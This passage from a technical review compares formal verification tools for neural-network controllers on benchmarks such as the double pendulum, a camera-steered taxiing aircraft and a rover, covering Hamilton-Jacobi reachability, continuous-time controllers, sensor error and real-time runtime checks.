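| Cart with swinging weight, 20 seconds | 232 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| Navigation, robust training | 5.2 | 7.6 |

If the new libraries account for the whole saving, analyzing the plant took at least two-thirds of the proof time on the double pendulum in 2025. In that case, an instantaneous network verifier would have made the proof at most about 1.5 times faster.

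The quadrotor result supports the same conclusion. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces and 50 control steps, which makes about 51,000 network queries. If each query took ten milliseconds, running them one after another would take less than nine of the 58 minutes.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) verifies a rover that steers around obstacles. The method gives each state a value, which is how close the rover could come to an obstacle within the horizon if every error were as harmful as possible. A positive value means that the state is safe. The method computes these values backwards in time, starting from the distances at the end of the horizon. At every point on a fine grid, it assumes the worst command that the network might give, so it needs a range of possible commands for each point.

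The grid had 100 values for each of four variables (two position coordinates, heading and time), or 100 million points. α,β-CROWN took about 30 minutes on a GPU to bound the network's commands at all of them. The rest of the calculation took about 20 seconds, so bounding the commands took almost 99 percent of the time. A verifier ten times as fast would have cut the total to just over three minutes.

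This experiment also measures how fast α,β-CROWN answers easy queries in bulk, which the annual verifier competition does not. The verifier averaged about 18 microseconds per grid point. In a simpler test with a network of 256 neurons and a million grid points, it averaged 17 microseconds per point, and the remaining calculation took 10 seconds.

For that simpler test, Lin and colleagues also ran NNV, which took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. The set of states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Their grid avoids the error that NNV accumulates over time but, as in tabulation, limits the method to a few state variables. Their solver also stores values only at grid points, so a strict proof would have to bound the error between those points.

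### Speed without new proofs

JuliaReach became up to three and a half times faster between 2025 and 2026, but its results on the quadrotor and docking problems were still "unknown". Sasaki and colleagues report that the outcomes of all four returning tools were essentially unchanged. JuliaReach failed on the quadrotor after about 10 seconds, and CORA failed on the double pendulum after less than 6. A faster tool would have returned "unknown" sooner, unless its developers had used the saved time to split the starting set into more pieces.

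Tighter sets can change the outcome of verification. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces the Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at the centre of a set and can be badly wrong near the edges, whereas a Chebyshev polynomial spreads its error over the whole set. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the bounds from a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 are 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev bounds are 1.3 times as wide.

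The gains for whole control loops were far smaller. With polynomials of degree 4, the new method could prove safety for starting sets 1.05 times as wide for cruise control, and 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide for the cart with the swinging weight. On two oscillators without neural networks, it proved properties that the Taylor version could not, because the Taylor version's sets grew uncontrollably after 17 and 21 of the 100 steps. These proofs cover a discrete-time version of each plant, so extending them to the moments between steps would need a further error bound.

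### Controllers that act continuously

A property can hold or fail depending on whether the controller updates its command continuously or holds each command for a while. In the single-pendulum problem, for example, the angle has to fall below 1 radian within half a second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this for a network that runs every 0.05 seconds, but immrax, which assumes continuous updates, found a run that misses the deadline.

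Most propagation tools cannot treat continuous updates at all, because they need a control step to propagate over. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues got around this with a simpler stand-in for the network. Their example is the taxiing aircraft that steers by camera images, with a second network generating the images. They divided its position and heading into 16,384 cells and treated each cell as follows:

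1. Simulate the aircraft from many states in the cell, and draw a somewhat larger region around the paths.
2. Fit a linear formula to the network's commands in that region.
3. Add an error band that is wide enough to cover the largest difference found between the formula and the network.
4. Use CORA to compute where the aircraft can go under any command within the band. If it can leave the region, enlarge the region and start again.

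ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then worked backwards from the edge of the runway to find the cells from which the aircraft can never leave it.

| Network updates per second | States from which the aircraft stays on the runway |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

The last result still needs a proof, because the error band in step 3 comes from samples and a verifier has to confirm that the network never leaves it. α,β-CROWN and nnenum failed to settle this query for about 80 percent of the cells. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues raised α,β-CROWN's time limit to 12 hours, but most queries still timed out. Checking all the unsettled cells for that long would take one machine about 18 years.

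The query's unusual form may explain part of the difficulty. The verifier has to check whether the network's output stays close to a formula in the inputs, but most verifiers are built to check the output against fixed limits, so ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues had to add a connection that carries the inputs past the network to its output.

Most of the queries that the tools settled confirmed the error band, but a few produced counterexamples that exceeded it by about 5 percent. Widening every band by 10 percent reduced the share of safe states only to 83 percent, so the result may well be right. But the proof still needs a faster verifier, or one designed for such queries.

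### Sensor error and cameras

In the HorizontalCAS study, a sensor error of 5 percent made the queries about 100 times slower, and the proof still failed. The rover studied by Lin and colleagues is a harder case because its position error grows with time. The rover estimates its position from camera images, and in the dark the error in each coordinate can grow by another 0.1 metres every second. Switching on the headlights removes the error but uses a lot of energy.

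Lin and colleagues used their proof to decide when the rover should turn on its lights. For each state, they calculated how long the rover can drive in the dark before it might reach a state from which even perfect sensing could not keep it safe. The rover switches on its lights just before that time runs out. Simulation would have been a poor substitute for the proof, because for a version of the controller without a neural network, 10,000 random runs from every grid point still missed many of the unsafe states.

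Controllers that use cameras are the hardest to verify if the verifier has to analyse the images. Cai and colleagues used thousands of GPU-hours to do this. Lin and colleagues avoided analysing the images for the taxiing aircraft. They compared the image network's estimates of position and heading with the true values on a set of test images, and treated the differences as sensor error. A simple formula gives the steering command from the two estimates, so the proof needed no verifier queries and took at most 2 seconds.

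The aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds as long as the errors remain within bounds that cover 99.68 percent of the test errors. With bounds that cover 99.7 percent, the proof fails for the original steering formula but succeeds for some others. This guarantee is weaker than one about the network itself, because it depends on the test images being typical, and an error outside the bounds could still take the aircraft off the runway.

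### Proofs that have to finish within a control step

A verifier can repeatedly check the next few seconds while the machine runs, instead of proving everything in advance. Each check starts from the machine's current state, which is known up to sensor error, rather than from every possible initial state. But the check has to finish while there is still time to act on the result.

The table uses competition results to compare the length of a control step with the shortest time CORA, CROWN-Reach or JuliaReach took to prove the property over the whole horizon.

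| Problem | Control step (s) | Fastest proof (s) | Proof time in control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, one safe case | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cart with swinging weight, 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Cruise control | 0.1 | 0.49 | 5 |
| Navigation, robust training | 0.2 | 2.3 | 11 |
| Attitude control | 0.1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Quadrotor | 0.1 | 33 | 334 |
| Double pendulum | 0.05 | 67 | 1,347 |

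Only the first two proofs would finish in time. A smaller starting set would need less splitting and could make the slower proofs much faster. However, the comparison overstates how fast the tools would run on a small robot, which doesn't have a 64-core processor like the competition server's.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes such a system on a one-tenth-scale self-driving car. By default, the program has 25 milliseconds to compute all the states the car could reach in the next second. The result determines whether the main controller may keep driving or a safety controller has to take over.

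To meet the deadline, the system guarantees nothing beyond one second. That can be enough if the safety controller can always bring the car to safety from wherever it takes over. The study left out a proof of this to concentrate on the switching. Its experiments can show how well the switching works, but they do not prove that the car never crashes.

A certificate can also be checked piece by piece. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) starts with an unverified neural network as the barrier function. While the machine runs, a monitor verifies the barrier conditions only in the region ahead of the present state, and it does not need access to the controller. The monitor can detect a faulty certificate before the machine depends on it, but a successful check again guarantees safety only for a limited time.

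Planning is more demanding because the computer has to compare many plans before each move. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) compute reachable sets for many candidate plans at once on a GPU. The planner then favours plans that achieve the task and keep these sets small.

GPUs work best when every calculation has the same shape, so Shen and Chou restrict the polynomials in their Taylor models. They keep all the linear terms but only the quadratic terms that involve time. For n state variables, each model then needs on the order of n² numbers, instead of n³ for a full quadratic model. With 72 variables, the most they tested, that is roughly 5,000 numbers instead of 370,000. The computed sets still contain every state the modeled system can reach, but they can be looser because the error interval must account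 for the missing terms.

Their tests included a real robot that pushes a T-shaped object. For such tasks the plant function is a neural network trained on data, because nobody has exact equations for how the object slides. The guarantee therefore holds for the real object only if the network's error stays within the assumed bounds, as with the approximated plants in the certificate benchmarks.
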